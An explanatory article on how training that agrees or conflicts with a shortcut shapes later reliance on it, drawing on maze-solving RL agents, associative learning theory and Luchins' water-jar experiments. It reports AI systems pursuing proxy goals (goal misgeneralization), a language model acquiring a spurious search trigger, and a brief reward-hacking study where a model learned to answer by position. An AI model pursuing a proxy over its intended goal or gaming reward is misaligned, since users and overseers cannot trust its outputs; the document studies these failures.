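# How training that agrees or conflicts with a shortcut shapes later reliance on it

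## What does it mean for training to agree or conflict with a shortcut?

In reinforcement learning, a learner (an animal, a person or a computer program) acts in some situation and then receives a reward, which may be food, money or a number that is higher when things went well. Over many attempts, it comes to favour the actions that led to more reward. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what the learner observes. Often several policies would have earned the same reward in training, but the trainer wanted only one of them. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers both study which policy the learner ends up with, and how far that depends on the situations it met in training.

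A computer program controls a mouse in a grid maze and earns one point when the mouse reaches a piece of cheese. In every training maze the cheese is in the top-left corner, so the program earns the point whether it follows the rule "go to the cheese" or ignores the cheese and follows the rule "go to the corner". *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) used mazes of this kind to study what such a program does when the cheese is later placed somewhere else. It built on *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which put the cheese in the upper right. The reward is correct in both versions, because the program earns it only by reaching the cheese.

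Going to the corner is a *shortcut*, a simple rule or cue that gives the right action in some situations for reasons unrelated to why the action is right. The mouse is rewarded for reaching the cheese, which happened to be in the corner. Going to the cheese is the *correct strategy*, the rule that earns the intended reward in every situation of interest, including those absent from training. A maze with the cheese in the corner is a *congruent case*, because both rules lead to the same action there. If the cheese is moved to the far side, the two rules lead to different actions, and the maze becomes a *conflict case* (psychologists usually say "incongruent"). But moving the cheese doesn't always create a conflict. If the cheese lies on the mouse's shortest path to the corner, a mouse heading for the corner still picks it up on the way. This is why the formal definition by Abdel Sadek and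 colleagues compares the best policies for each goal.

The *conflict share*, α, is the fraction of training situations that are conflict cases. If a mouse trains in 1,000 mazes and 20 are conflict cases, α is 0.02. When α is 0, training always agrees with the shortcut, and when α is 1, the shortcut misleads the mouse in every maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained their program at both extremes and at shares from one maze in 100,000 to one in ten.

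### Shortcuts built on past reward

The corner rule relies on a place, but other shortcuts rely on reward. A *reward heuristic* is a shortcut that uses past or immediate reward as a guide to which action is best. For example, a chess novice who has learned from many games that losing valuable pieces usually goes badly may never consider giving up the queen, even in a position where doing so forces a win. Zhang, Langenkamp and colleagues (2025) study failures like this in *Similar failures of consideration arise in human and machine planning*. They call the underlying process value generalization. People use past experience of reward to predict which actions will be rewarded next, and the actions with a high predicted value come to mind first. This helps people cope with more options than they could evaluate, using little effort, but it fails when the best action resembles actions that led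 to losses in the past.

A *shaping reward* sounds similar and is a different thing. It is an extra reward that a designer adds to guide learning, as distinct from the reward for the task itself. A designer might give the mouse a small bonus for every step that takes it nearer the cheese, so that it needn't stumble on the cheese by luck before it learns anything. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when such bonuses are harmless. Give each state $s$ of the maze a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and whenever the mouse moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ pay it

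$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the rate at which the learner discounts later rewards. The mouse gains by moving to a higher potential and loses by moving back, so it can't profit from going round in circles, and the best policy with the bonuses is also the best policy without them. Bonuses of other forms carry no such general guarantee. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, describes what can go wrong: the learner settles on a policy that is best for the task plus the bonuses and second-rate for the task.

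A shaping reward is something the designer gives, while a reward heuristic is something the learner does. A designer who rewarded the mouse for each step towards the top-left corner would be using a poor shaping reward. If the mouse afterwards kept moving in the direction that had once been rewarded, it would be using a reward heuristic. The distinction is not sharp, at least for potential-based bonuses. Wiewiora proved that a learner receiving them makes exactly the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but starts with higher value estimates for high-potential states. A learner's initial estimates and the bonuses it receives in training can therefore lead to identical behaviour, which is one reason it is hard to work out afterwards where a shortcut came from.

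### Measuring reliance

*Reliance* is how far a learner follows the shortcut when the correct strategy would lead it to do something else. Researchers usually measure it by testing the learner on congruent and conflict cases that are otherwise as alike as possible, and comparing its accuracy on the two. For the mouse, that means keeping the walls and the starting square and moving only the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran one such set of 122 mazes. The match is rarely perfect, since cheese in a new place may also be farther away, but it removes most other reasons why one maze might be harder than another.

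Suppose two mice take a test like this. The figures are invented.

| | Congruent cases | Conflict cases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse A | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| Mouse B | 95% | 20% | 75 points |

Both mice score 95% when the cheese lies in the corner (congruent mazes), but when it lies elsewhere (conflict mazes), mouse A scores 90% and mouse B scores 20%. A test without conflict mazes therefore can't distinguish them. A longer test doesn't help, because testing on 10,000 congruent mazes only measures the same 95% more precisely. Adding a few conflict mazes helps little if the tester reports a single overall score. With 2 conflict mazes in every 100, mouse A scores 0.98 × 95 + 0.02 × 90 = 94.9% and mouse B scores 0.98 × 95 + 0.02 × 20 = 93.5%, a difference that most people would attribute to noise. With equal numbers of congruent and conflict mazes, the scores are 92.5% and 57.5%.

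Real results can resemble the invented ones. *Experts' Misinterpretation of Box Plots* (Lem, Onghena and colleagues, 2014) studied charts that draw a box around the middle half of a set of numbers, with a line at the median. Many readers think a larger section of the box contains more observations, but it means the observations are more spread out. Participants saw pairs of box plots of exam marks and chose the group with more students above 10 out of 20. Judging by the area of the box gave the right answer on congruent items and the wrong one on conflict items. In an earlier experiment, university students had scored 90.4% on congruent items and 63.0% on conflict items, a gap of 27.4 points. Experts, who worked with box plots regularly, scored 97.8% and 95.2%. They still took longer on the conflict items they got right, about 4.2 seconds against 3.7 on congruent items, so a shortcut may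 slow people down even when it rarely leads them to a wrong answer.

Measuring accuracy alone can miss a model's reliance on a shortcut. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model (a program that reads and writes text) to answer questions using a web search and a program for running code, and rewarded it for correct final answers. In one training run, every factual question carried a label that looked like an entry in a web index, and no maths question did, so "search when the label appears" was a workable shortcut. They then added the label to maths problems. On one set of school-level problems absent from training, the model searched the web 40.1% of the time with the label and 0.9% of the time without it. Its accuracy was similar, at 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without. A model can run an unnecessary search, ignore the results and still solve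 the problem.

### Reliance or incompetence

Mouse B may also score 20% because it is bad at those mazes. Perhaps it gets lost away from the top-left corner, or doesn't recognize cheese anywhere else. Its 95% on congruent cases doesn't rule this out, because the shortcut alone is enough to produce that score. To tell the two explanations apart, someone has to watch what B does when it fails. If it runs straight to the empty top-left corner, it is relying on the shortcut, but if it gets stuck in a dead end, it is probably just lost.

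*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two different ways one program failed. The program had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. In training it shared the space with an expert that already visited them in that order, so following the expert worked. When the researchers flipped the program's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, it steered past the obstacles and followed the partner from sphere to sphere, collecting penalties all the way. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1, but the program finished well below zero, a score that clumsiness alone would be unlikely to produce. Shah and colleagues call this competent kind of failure goal misgeneralization. They reserve the term for cases where the learner is capable of the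 intended task in the new setting, which they judge by whether a little extra tuning would get it there.

Which wrong answer people choose gives similar evidence. In the box-plot experiment, 75% of the experts' errors on conflict items matched the answer suggested by the area of the box. Participants chose from three answers, two of them wrong, so careless errors would have matched about half the time. The higher rate suggests that the shortcut caused some of these errors, but the experts made too few errors for the exact figure to be reliable.

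B's 20% could also overstate how often it goes after the cheese, because a mouse that ignores cheese will still bump into some of it on the way to the corner. Langosco and colleagues estimated this kind of accidental success for another game, CoinRun, by working out how often an agent would hit a target it could not see. If the accidental rate in B's mazes were also about 20%, B's reliance on the shortcut would be total.

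### Whether training did it

Even if B passes all these checks and really does run to the corner, training may not have caused this. B might have favoured corners from the start, and training with the cheese in the corner might merely have given it no reason to stop. We need a comparison group that never had the training to tell these possibilities apart.

Zhang and colleagues ran that comparison on people, using a computer game about a railway yard. Players earned points by pushing cargo onto targets and lost points when a moving train hit something. They could also flip a switch to turn the train. In training, turning the train away from cargo was often worthwhile, while pushing cargo in front of the train only ever lost points. The test included two kinds of problem that training had left out. In Switch Sacrifice problems, the best action was to turn the train away from valuable cargo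 even though it would hit less valuable cargo instead, so the habit of turning trains away from cargo still led to the right action. In Push Sacrifice problems, the best action was to push less valuable cargo into the train's path to save valuable cargo, which a habit learned in training would rule out.

Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned participants either to play 60 training rounds or to skip the training. Trained participants scored 66.0% on Switch Sacrifice problems and 17.4% on Push Sacrifice problems, while untrained participants scored 53.1% and 15.6%. People were already bad at Push Sacrifice problems, and training failed to fix this. Without the untrained group for comparison, the 17.4% could have looked like evidence that training had taught people not to push.

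In the same figures, the gap between scores on the two kinds of problem was 37.5 points without training and 48.6 points with it, which alone would suggest that training increased reliance. But the gap widened because scores rose on the other kind of problem; scores on Push Sacrifice problems didn't fall. Training could still have made people somewhat more reluctant to push, if a gain in general skill hid the effect. Supporting a claim that training increased reliance therefore requires at least both scores from both groups, not just the difference between them.

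Zhang and colleagues got a different result on the same game from a machine planner. In it, a neural network trained on the same types of problem estimated the value of each action and so steered the planner towards some actions before others. The planner had no special trouble with Push Sacrifice problems when the network was removed, but it did worse on them with the network in place, so here training did create the failure. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people differed from the planner because they brought relevant experience to the game. Even adults with no training on the game usually have opinions about putting things in front of trains.

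With programs the difficulty is often the reverse. An untrained program may be unable to do the task at all, so we can learn little about shortcuts from its failures. A better comparison is a program that had the same training with the shortcut removed. Yang and colleagues made both comparisons. The label raised the rate of web searches on the school-level problems by 0.1 points in the model before training, by 1.4 points after training on the same questions without labels, and by 39.2 points after training in which the label went with factual questions. Each trained model comes from a single run, but a difference that large is hard to attribute to chance, and training in general can't explain it. Removing the shortcut isn't always possible, since every maze has corners, but it would be possible for the dish that Abdel Sadek and colleagues placed under the cheese in some of their mazes.

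A comparison of agreeing and conflicting training with no baseline needs the most care, because it can't show how much each kind of training changed reliance on the shortcut. Suppose mice trained only on congruent mazes score 20% on conflict cases, and mice trained on an even mixture score 90%. If capable mice with neither kind of training would also score 20%, agreeing training had no effect, and the whole 70-point difference comes from the conflict cases reducing reliance in the other group. If they would score 60%, agreeing training increased reliance and the mixture reduced it.

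### Three questions to keep apart

It therefore helps to ask three questions separately. Has the learner learned the shortcut, meaning that it acts on the shortcut when the correct strategy calls for a different action? Did training strengthen the shortcut? Does the shortcut appear in *held-out conditions*, types of situation that the experimenter uses only for testing? A yes to one question doesn't imply a yes to the others. For example, trained players of the railway game did badly on Push Sacrifice problems, a held-out condition, but there is no sign that training lowered their scores.

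When α is 0, every conflict case is a held-out condition, so a single test shows both that the learner has the shortcut and that the shortcut persists outside training. Once training includes some conflict cases, a learner can handle those correctly and still follow the shortcut in new ones. For example, a mouse might learn to find the cheese in all the places where training put it, but still run for the corner when the cheese is somewhere new. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes a similar program, trained by Langosco and colleagues. In its training mazes, the cheese could be anywhere in a five-by-five block of squares at the top right, so the exact corner was already an imperfect guide to the cheese's location. When the cheese was outside that block, the program went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others.

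## Why does a shortcut survive training that never contradicts it?

If the cheese is in the corner of every training maze, a corner-seeking mouse would earn no more reward by seeking cheese instead. Theories of learning explain the shortcut's survival in different ways. In one, the learner weighs hypotheses about which rule is right. In another, it adjusts how much it relies on each cue whenever the outcome differs from what it expected. A third approach sets aside how learning works and looks for policies that score well enough that training could stop at them. The theories predict different results once training includes a few cases that conflict with the shortcut. They also differ on whether training that agrees with the shortcut strengthens it or leaves it unchanged.

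### Weighing two rules against each other

Imagine a learner that considers only two hypotheses: that the shortcut picks out the rewarded action, and that the correct strategy does. After each training case it updates its odds by Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{shortcut}\mid\text{outcome})}{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{outcome})}=\frac{P(\text{shortcut})}{P(\text{correct})}\times\frac{P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{shortcut})}{P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{correct})}$$

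The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how much better one hypothesis predicted the outcome than the other. Suppose the feedback is noisy, so that the correct action under the true rule is rewarded 90% of the time and the alternative is rewarded the other 10%. In a congruent case, the same action is correct under both hypotheses. If that action is rewarded, the outcome had a probability of 0.9 under both, and if it isn't, the probability was 0.1 under both. The ratio is 1 either way, so the odds don't change.

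If the learner starts with odds of 4 to 1 for the shortcut (80% confidence), the odds are still 4 to 1 after a thousand congruent cases. In a conflict case, the correct strategy's action usually succeeds. That outcome has a probability of 0.1 under the shortcut hypothesis and 0.9 under the correct one, so the odds fall to a ninth of what they were.

| Conflict cases that favour the correct strategy | Odds for the shortcut | Confidence in the shortcut |
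|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.44 | 31% |
| 2 | 0.049 | 4.7% |
| 3 | 0.0055 | 0.5% |

Because of the noise, about one conflict case in ten goes the other way and multiplies the odds by 9, which slows the learner only a little. Only the number of conflict cases matters for this learner, not their share of training, so three conflict cases have the same effect among ten congruent cases as among ten million.

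A shortcut can survive even when the reward is accurate. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the right answer to every question in the biased training set was option A, so rewarding correct answers taught a language model to choose by position.

Reliance on the shortcut could still grow while the evidence stays neutral, for example if the learner changes how it acts on its odds. If it favors the shortcut over the intended rule by 4 to 1, it might follow the shortcut in 80% of cases where the two rules conflict, or it might always follow the more likely rule, which is the shortcut. If practice moves it from the first habit to the second, reliance rises although its beliefs haven't changed.

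The other is that the ratio is exactly 1 only if both hypotheses predict success equally often. Congruent cases can favour the shortcut if it looks more dependable than the correct strategy. Suppose the learner expects the shortcut to work 90% of the time and the correct strategy only 80%, perhaps because corners are easier to spot than cheese. If 90 out of 100 congruent cases then succeed, the odds in favour of the shortcut grow by a factor of $(0.9/0.8)^{90}\times(0.1/0.2)^{10}\approx 39$, from 4 to 1 to about 157 to 1.

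### Learning from prediction errors

A learner can keep a weight for each cue instead of using hypotheses. *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning* (Rescorla and Wagner, 1972) proposed a rule of this kind for animals, in which the weights change in proportion to the difference between the reward the animal receives and the reward it expected from all the cues together. Engineers know essentially the same rule as least mean squares, as *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* (Gershman, 2015) points out. It is also commonly called the delta rule.

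Take two cues, each with the value +1 or −1. The correct cue $x_C$ always matches the right answer $y$. The shortcut cue $x_S$ matches it with probability $1-\alpha$, where α is the conflict share. The learner predicts $v = w_C x_C + w_S x_S$, and after seeing the answer it changes each weight by

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\, x_i\,(y - v),$$

where η is the learning rate. It helps to follow the sum of the weights, $s = w_C + w_S$, and their difference, $d = w_C - w_S$.

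In a congruent case both cues equal $y$, so the prediction is $ys$ and the error is $y(1-s)$. Both weights change by $\eta(1-s)$, which moves their sum $s$ towards 1 by $2\eta(1-s)$ and leaves their difference unchanged.

In a conflict case, $x_S = -y$, so the prediction is $yd$ and the error is $y(1-d)$. The weight on the correct cue rises by $\eta(1-d)$ and the weight on the shortcut falls by the same amount. The difference $d$ therefore moves towards 1 by $2\eta(1-d)$, while the sum of the two weights doesn't change.

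Averaged over training, the learner closes the gap in the sum at a rate of $2(1-\alpha)\eta$ per trial and the gap in the difference at a rate of $2\alpha\eta$. The difference decides what happens in a conflict case, because the learner gives the right answer there only if $d$ is positive. So α sets the speed at which the learner drops the shortcut, and at α = 0 the speed is zero. With η = 0.05 and both weights starting at zero, the average results after 1,000 trials are:

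| Conflict share α | Rate for the sum | Rate for the difference | Difference $d$ | Weight on correct cue | Weight on shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.098 | 0.002 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At α = 0.02, the weight on the shortcut rises to about 0.45 over roughly the first 39 trials, then falls toward its end point for the rest of training.

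If the learner starts with a shortcut, say $w_S = 0.8$ and $w_C = 0$, a thousand congruent trials change the weights to 0.9 and 0.1. The difference $w_C - w_S$ is still −0.8, so the learner still follows the shortcut in every conflict case. If a fraction α = 0.02 of trials are conflict cases, the correct cue starts to dominate after about 294 trials. With α = 0.2, this takes about 29 trials. Both totals include roughly six conflict cases. This learner needs more conflict cases than the Bayesian one did, but its switch to the correct cue also depends on how many it has seen.

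Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed the same arrangement of cues for classifiers trained by gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. They used error measures that shrink as the classifier becomes more confident in a right answer, which makes unlearning much slower. With an exponential error measure, the shortcut weight in the two-cue calculation levels off at $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$, about 1.95 when α is 0.02. The weight on the correct cue eventually becomes much larger, but it grows only with the logarithm of training time. Nagarajan and colleagues proved more generally that the shortcut's relative influence fades in proportion to $1/\ln t$ after $t$ units of training, and fades more slowly the more often the shortcut agrees with the answer. The classifier learns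 the shortcut in the early steps, while every example still produces a large error, and the later steps are too small to remove it quickly.

### Blocking and overshadowing

The two-cue calculation assumed that the learner starts with no preference and notices both cues equally. Animal experiments show what can happen when either assumption is wrong.

*Blocking* occurs when a cue that was learned first limits learning about a cue added later. Kamin (1967) gave the classic demonstration in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*. Rats first learned that a noise came before an electric shock. Then the noise and a light came on together, followed by the same shock. As Jones and Pearce (2014) describe in *The fate of redundant cues*, the light gained very little control over the rats' behaviour, much less than in a control group that had only ever met the noise and light together.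 In the terms above, the noise had already brought the sum of the weights to 1, so no error remained to drive learning about the light. When Kamin made the shock stronger whenever the light was present, the rats did learn about the light, as they should if learning depends on surprise. Similarly, when a learner already has a working shortcut, agreeing training teaches it little about the correct cue, even though that cue is paired with reward every time.

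*Overshadowing* needs no head start. When two cues appear together from the beginning, the more noticeable one takes most of the learning. Sosa and Treviño (2026), in *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability*, give the example of a squirrel that finds fruit under a tree with a distinctive shape and, in season, a strong smell. The squirrel learns to follow the smell, and out of season it fails to recognise the tree. To put this into the delta rule, give each cue its own learning rate, called its salience, $a_S$ for the shortcut and $a_C$ for the correct cue. Starting from zero, congruent training ends with a shortcut weight of

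$$w_S = \frac{a_S}{a_S + a_C}.$$

If the shortcut is three times as salient as the correct cue, its weight is 0.75 and the correct cue's is 0.25, so $d$ has fallen from 0 to −0.5. Training in which the cues always agree is therefore enough to make a learner with no initial leaning follow the shortcut when they conflict.

Animal experiments don't always match the formulas. *Selectivity in associative learning* lists demonstrations of blocking in taste aversion, spatial learning and human judgements of cause, but Sosa and Treviño also report 15 failed attempts by one group to reproduce it in rats and mice. The psychologist Fabian Soto replied that differences in salience between the two cues could have caused some of the failures, because rodents tend to notice tones more readily than lights. Overshadowing sometimes appears after a single pairing. The delta rule doesn't allow this, because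 on the first trial neither cue has reduced the error yet. Prior learning and salience can both protect a shortcut, but how strongly they do so depends on the cues.

### When following the shortcut is good enough

Training rarely finds the best policy. It stops at one that scores well, and if few training cases conflict with the shortcut, a policy that fails all of those cases may score well enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalized this observation as a theorem.

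They call each version of an environment, such as one particular maze, a *level*. Write $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ for the average discounted reward that policy π earns in level θ when the goal is $R$. There is a true goal $R$ (reach the cheese) and a proxy goal $\tilde R$ (reach the corner). A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true one:

$$\arg\max_\pi V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_\pi V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

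A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal earns a return on the true goal more than $C$ below the maximum. Suppose two equally short routes lead to the corner and the cheese lies on one of them. A corner-seeking mouse may take either route, so it may miss the cheese, and the maze counts as distinguishing if $C$ is small enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore speak of "possibly" distinguishing levels.

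Theorem 1 assumes that all returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. During training, a share α of levels are C-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. After training, the share of C-distinguishing levels rises to β. A policy is acceptable if its average training return is within ε of the best possible. The theorem states that if α ≤ ε, some acceptable policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly after training and falls more than βC short of the best return on the true goal.

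The proof builds a policy that follows the proxy everywhere. By definition, this policy earns as much as the best policy in non-distinguishing levels. In distinguishing levels, it earns at least 0 and the best policy earns at most 1, so it falls short by at most 1. Its total shortfall in training is therefore at most α, which is no more than ε.

For example, a mouse might train on 1,000 mazes in which the best policy earns an average of 0.9 after discounting. Twenty are conflict cases, so α is 0.02, and the mouse passes if its average return is within ε = 0.03 of the best. A mouse that always runs to the corner misses the cheese in those twenty mazes and averages 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.882, which is only 0.018 below the best, so it passes. If every later maze is a conflict case, its return drops to 0. With 200 conflict mazes in training, it would have averaged 0.72, a shortfall of 0.18, and training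 would have had to continue. The condition α ≤ ε is sufficient for the shortcut to pass but slightly stricter than necessary. Here the mouse passes up to an α of 0.033, because it loses 0.9 rather than a full point for each missed cheese.

The theorem shows that a bad policy can pass, but not that training will find it rather than an equally acceptable policy that goes for the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say explicitly that they describe what is possible and don't model which policies training favours. (Their second theorem shows that an objective based on worst-case regret would rule such a policy out.) In their experiments with ordinary training, programs kept following the proxy until α reached about 10% when the proxy was the corner, but only about 1% when it was a dish that usually sat under the cheese. Training for much longer helped slightly with the dish, as it should if more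 training means a smaller ε. But a program that still follows the proxy when nearly one maze in ten contradicts it misses a lot of reward, and a tenfold difference between two similar mazes is hard to explain by ε alone, so some shortcuts must be easier for training to settle on than others.

### What breaks the tie

At α = 0, both rules earn the same reward, so something else about the learner or the task must determine which one the learner adopts. Langosco and colleagues expected a learner to adopt a proxy when it is simpler than the intended goal, fits the learner's inductive biases better, or gives more frequent feedback.

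A preference for simplicity can make a classifier rely on a shortcut even when the correct cue is perfectly reliable. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a classifier to separate images of the digits 0 to 4 from images of 5 to 9, and added a two-valued cue, like a background colour, that usually matched the class. The digits alone were enough to classify every training image, but the more often the cue matched the class in training, the worse the classifier did when they reversed the cue at test. They traced this to a preference for small weights. Separating all the images by their digits takes large weights, because a larger set includes more images that are hard to separate. Smaller weights are enough if the classifier uses the cue for the majority of images, where it matches the class, and learns the digits only for the exceptions, so it learns little about digits when there are few exceptions.

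In a neural network, a feature that is faster to learn can similarly overshadow another. According to *Gradient Starvation* (2020), when two features of the training data are strongly correlated, gradient descent learns the faster one first, which leaves little error to drive learning of the other.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) measured salience directly. They trained programs to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross, that differed from other possible goals in both colour and shape, so the reward didn't indicate which feature mattered. They then offered each program pairs of objects, 276 in all, and recorded which object it went to first. A program trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds.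 Brown and Young fitted a model, partly inspired by Rescorla and Wagner's, that gives each feature its own learning rate. The fitted rates were about 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. With these rates, the overshadowing formula gives the cross shape two-thirds of the weight when it competes with red and the diamond shape 44%, which matches the switch in preference. Because the rates were fitted to the same behaviour, the match describes that behaviour more than it tests the formula.

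Programs don't always rely on the same kind of feature. Brown and Young's programs tended to rely on shape over colour. Langosco and colleagues trained a program to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched the original target in colour but not shape, 89% of the time. Both groups used similar image-processing networks. Salience seems to depend on details such as the background. In Brown and Young's mazes, the least salient feature was black, which was also the colour of the walls.

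A proxy also has an advantage when it gives more frequent feedback than the true goal. Langosco and colleagues compare this to human evolution, where natural selection favours having many descendants but people mostly pursue food and love. Eating has results within hours, while effects on the number of descendants take generations to appear, so a creature with a short life can learn much more about food. In some settings, a limited learner even does better on the true goal by pursuing such a proxy.

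Finally, the learner may already favor one feature. The Bayesian account represents this preference as prior odds, and the delta rule represents it as starting weights. Brown and Young created such a preference by training programs on two goals in turn. A program trained to reach red diamonds and then red crosses came to value the cross shape much less than a program trained only on red crosses, much as the noise stopped Kamin's rats from learning about the light. Its preference for red grew stronger instead. Across all the programs, the goals used in training mattered much more than their order. Brown and Young's full model predicted the preferred object in 88% of clear-cut pairs, compared with 87% for a version that included both goals but not their order and 77% for a version that used only the latest goal.

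### Strengthened or left alone?

The accounts make different predictions about congruent cases:

| Account | Congruent cases only | More congruent cases, same number of conflict cases |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, rules equally dependable | Odds unchanged | No effect |
| Delta rule, cues equally salient | Shortcut's weight may rise, but choices in conflict cases don't change | No effect |
| Delta rule, shortcut more salient | Choices can shift towards the shortcut | Slower unlearning |
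| Approximate reward maximisation | No prediction | Shortcut becomes acceptable once α ≤ ε |

The second row shows that whether training appears to strengthen a shortcut can depend on the test. When the two cues are equally salient and the learner starts from zero, training in which they agree gives the shortcut a weight of 0.5. An experimenter who then presents the shortcut cue alone will find that it has an effect and conclude that training strengthened it. But if the experimenter sets the two cues against each other, the learner will show no preference, so reliance as defined by conflict cases hasn't increased.

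Some animal experiments suggest that a cue that is always followed by reward gains more strength than the delta rule predicts. Jones and Pearce gave rats sugar water after a cue A, and also after A together with X, so X was always followed by sugar but added no information. The same rats got sugar after B with Y and none after C with Y, so sugar followed Y only half the time. The delta rule predicts a final weight of 0 for X, because A already predicts the sugar, and about one-third for Y. The rats responded more to X than to Y. The effect was clear in one test, absent in a second and modest in the two combined, but earlier experiments had found it in rats, pigeons and people. If a cue gains strength just from always being followed by reward, then training that agrees with a shortcut strengthens it even when a better cue is available.

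Fixing the number of conflict cases and adding congruent ones separates the accounts more cleanly. With twenty conflict cases out of 100, α is 0.2, and with the same twenty out of 10,000, it is 0.002. The simple Bayesian learner would be equally free of the shortcut in both sets. Approximate reward maximisation would permit the shortcut in the larger set at any ε of 0.002 or more. If the shortcut is three times as salient as the correct cue, the delta rule gives a result in between, because the congruent cases that follow each conflict case undo a quarter of its effect on $d$.

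Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one with a cue that agreed with the class and one with a cue that disagreed, then duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the others by ten to one. The duplicates contained no new information, yet networks trained on the lopsided set relied more on the cue. A learner that only weighed the evidence for two equally dependable rules would have ignored the duplicates. The result distinguishes less clearly between the other accounts, because a network that draws images at random also sees fewer disagreeing images in the same number of steps. An experiment that showed every disagreeing image equally often to networks trained on the balanced and lopsided sets would settle that.

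Another test changes the value of the shortcut after agreeing training ends. Suppose the mouse now visits mazes that contain no cheese and finds nothing in the corner. The delta rule changes only the weights of cues that are present, so the mouse should lose interest in corners but value cheese as much as before. *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks* shows the same property in simulations where a light and a tone are first trained together, and further training with the light alone leaves the tone's weight unchanged. A Bayesian learner that tracks its uncertainty about each weight would instead raise its estimate for the cheese, because the earlier training implies that the two weights add up to the reward, and the corner has turned out to be worth nothing.

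Gershman reviews experiments in which animals behaved as the Bayesian learner would. After training with two cues together, presenting one of them without reward increased responding to the other. Sosa and Treviño describe a rival explanation, in which the animals learned about both cues during training but the stronger cue masked the weaker one at the test. Under either explanation, training in which the cues agreed taught the animals more about the neglected cue than their behaviour showed.

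## Do people keep a rule of thumb that worked throughout their training?

The theories above disagree about whether congruent training strengthens a shortcut. Psychologists have gathered evidence on this since the 1940s, beginning with arithmetic puzzles about jars of water.

### The water-jar experiments

In *Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1942), Abraham Luchins asked people how to measure out an amount of water with three jars of known sizes. If jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100, the answer is to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice, which gives the formula B − A − 2C.

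Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, describes the usual series of eleven problems. Only the long formula solves the first six, the set problems. The next two, the critical problems, also have a much shorter solution. On the ninth, the extinction problem, the formula fails and only the short method works. The last two are critical problems again. These examples come from a later study, *Mind the Trap*:

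| Problem | Jar A | Jar B | Jar C | Target | B − A − 2C gives | A − C gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | 18 |
| Critical | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Extinction | 14 | 39 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

In one group of college freshmen, 77% of solutions to the first two critical problems used the long formula, as did more than 60% of solutions to the last two. Luchins called this the *Einstellung* effect, from a German word for a mental set.

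The shortcut here is to repeat whatever worked last time, and the correct strategy is to look at each problem afresh. The two clearly conflict on the extinction problem. The conflict is less clear on the critical problems, because the formula and a shorter method both give the right amount. Shulman pointed out that someone who knows the formula can apply it in a few seconds, so looking for a shorter method might well take longer. Repeating the formula on a critical problem is therefore a habit but not necessarily a mistake.

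Luchins also said that solving more set problems after the first made no difference, though he gave no systematic evidence. *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* (Crooks and McNeil, 2009) tested this by randomly assigning 81 students to solve between 0 and 40 set problems first. The table gives the percentage of students who used the short method on both critical problems in a pair and the percentage who solved the extinction problem between the two pairs.

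| Set problems | Solved extinction problem | Short method, first pair | Short method, second pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 89% | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 100% | 27% | 73% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| 20 | 75% | 12% | 38% |
| 40 | 43% | 7% | 29% |

Judging by the percentages, the groups had only 9 to 21 people each, so each figure is rough, but the trend is large. On the first critical pair, most of the change came with the first set problem, which may be what Luchins had noticed. Performance on the extinction problem did not clearly drop until students had done 20 set problems. After 40, only 6 of 14 students solved it, compared with 20 of the 21 who had done none.

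This is evidence that training strengthened the shortcut. Untrained students did well on the extinction problem, and practice made students worse at it. In the railway game, by contrast, untrained players already did badly where the habit would mislead them. Tiredness could have played a part, since the students with no set problems didn't do other puzzles instead. But 79 of the 81 students solved both of the first critical problems by one method or the other, so those who had practised longer had not simply stopped trying.

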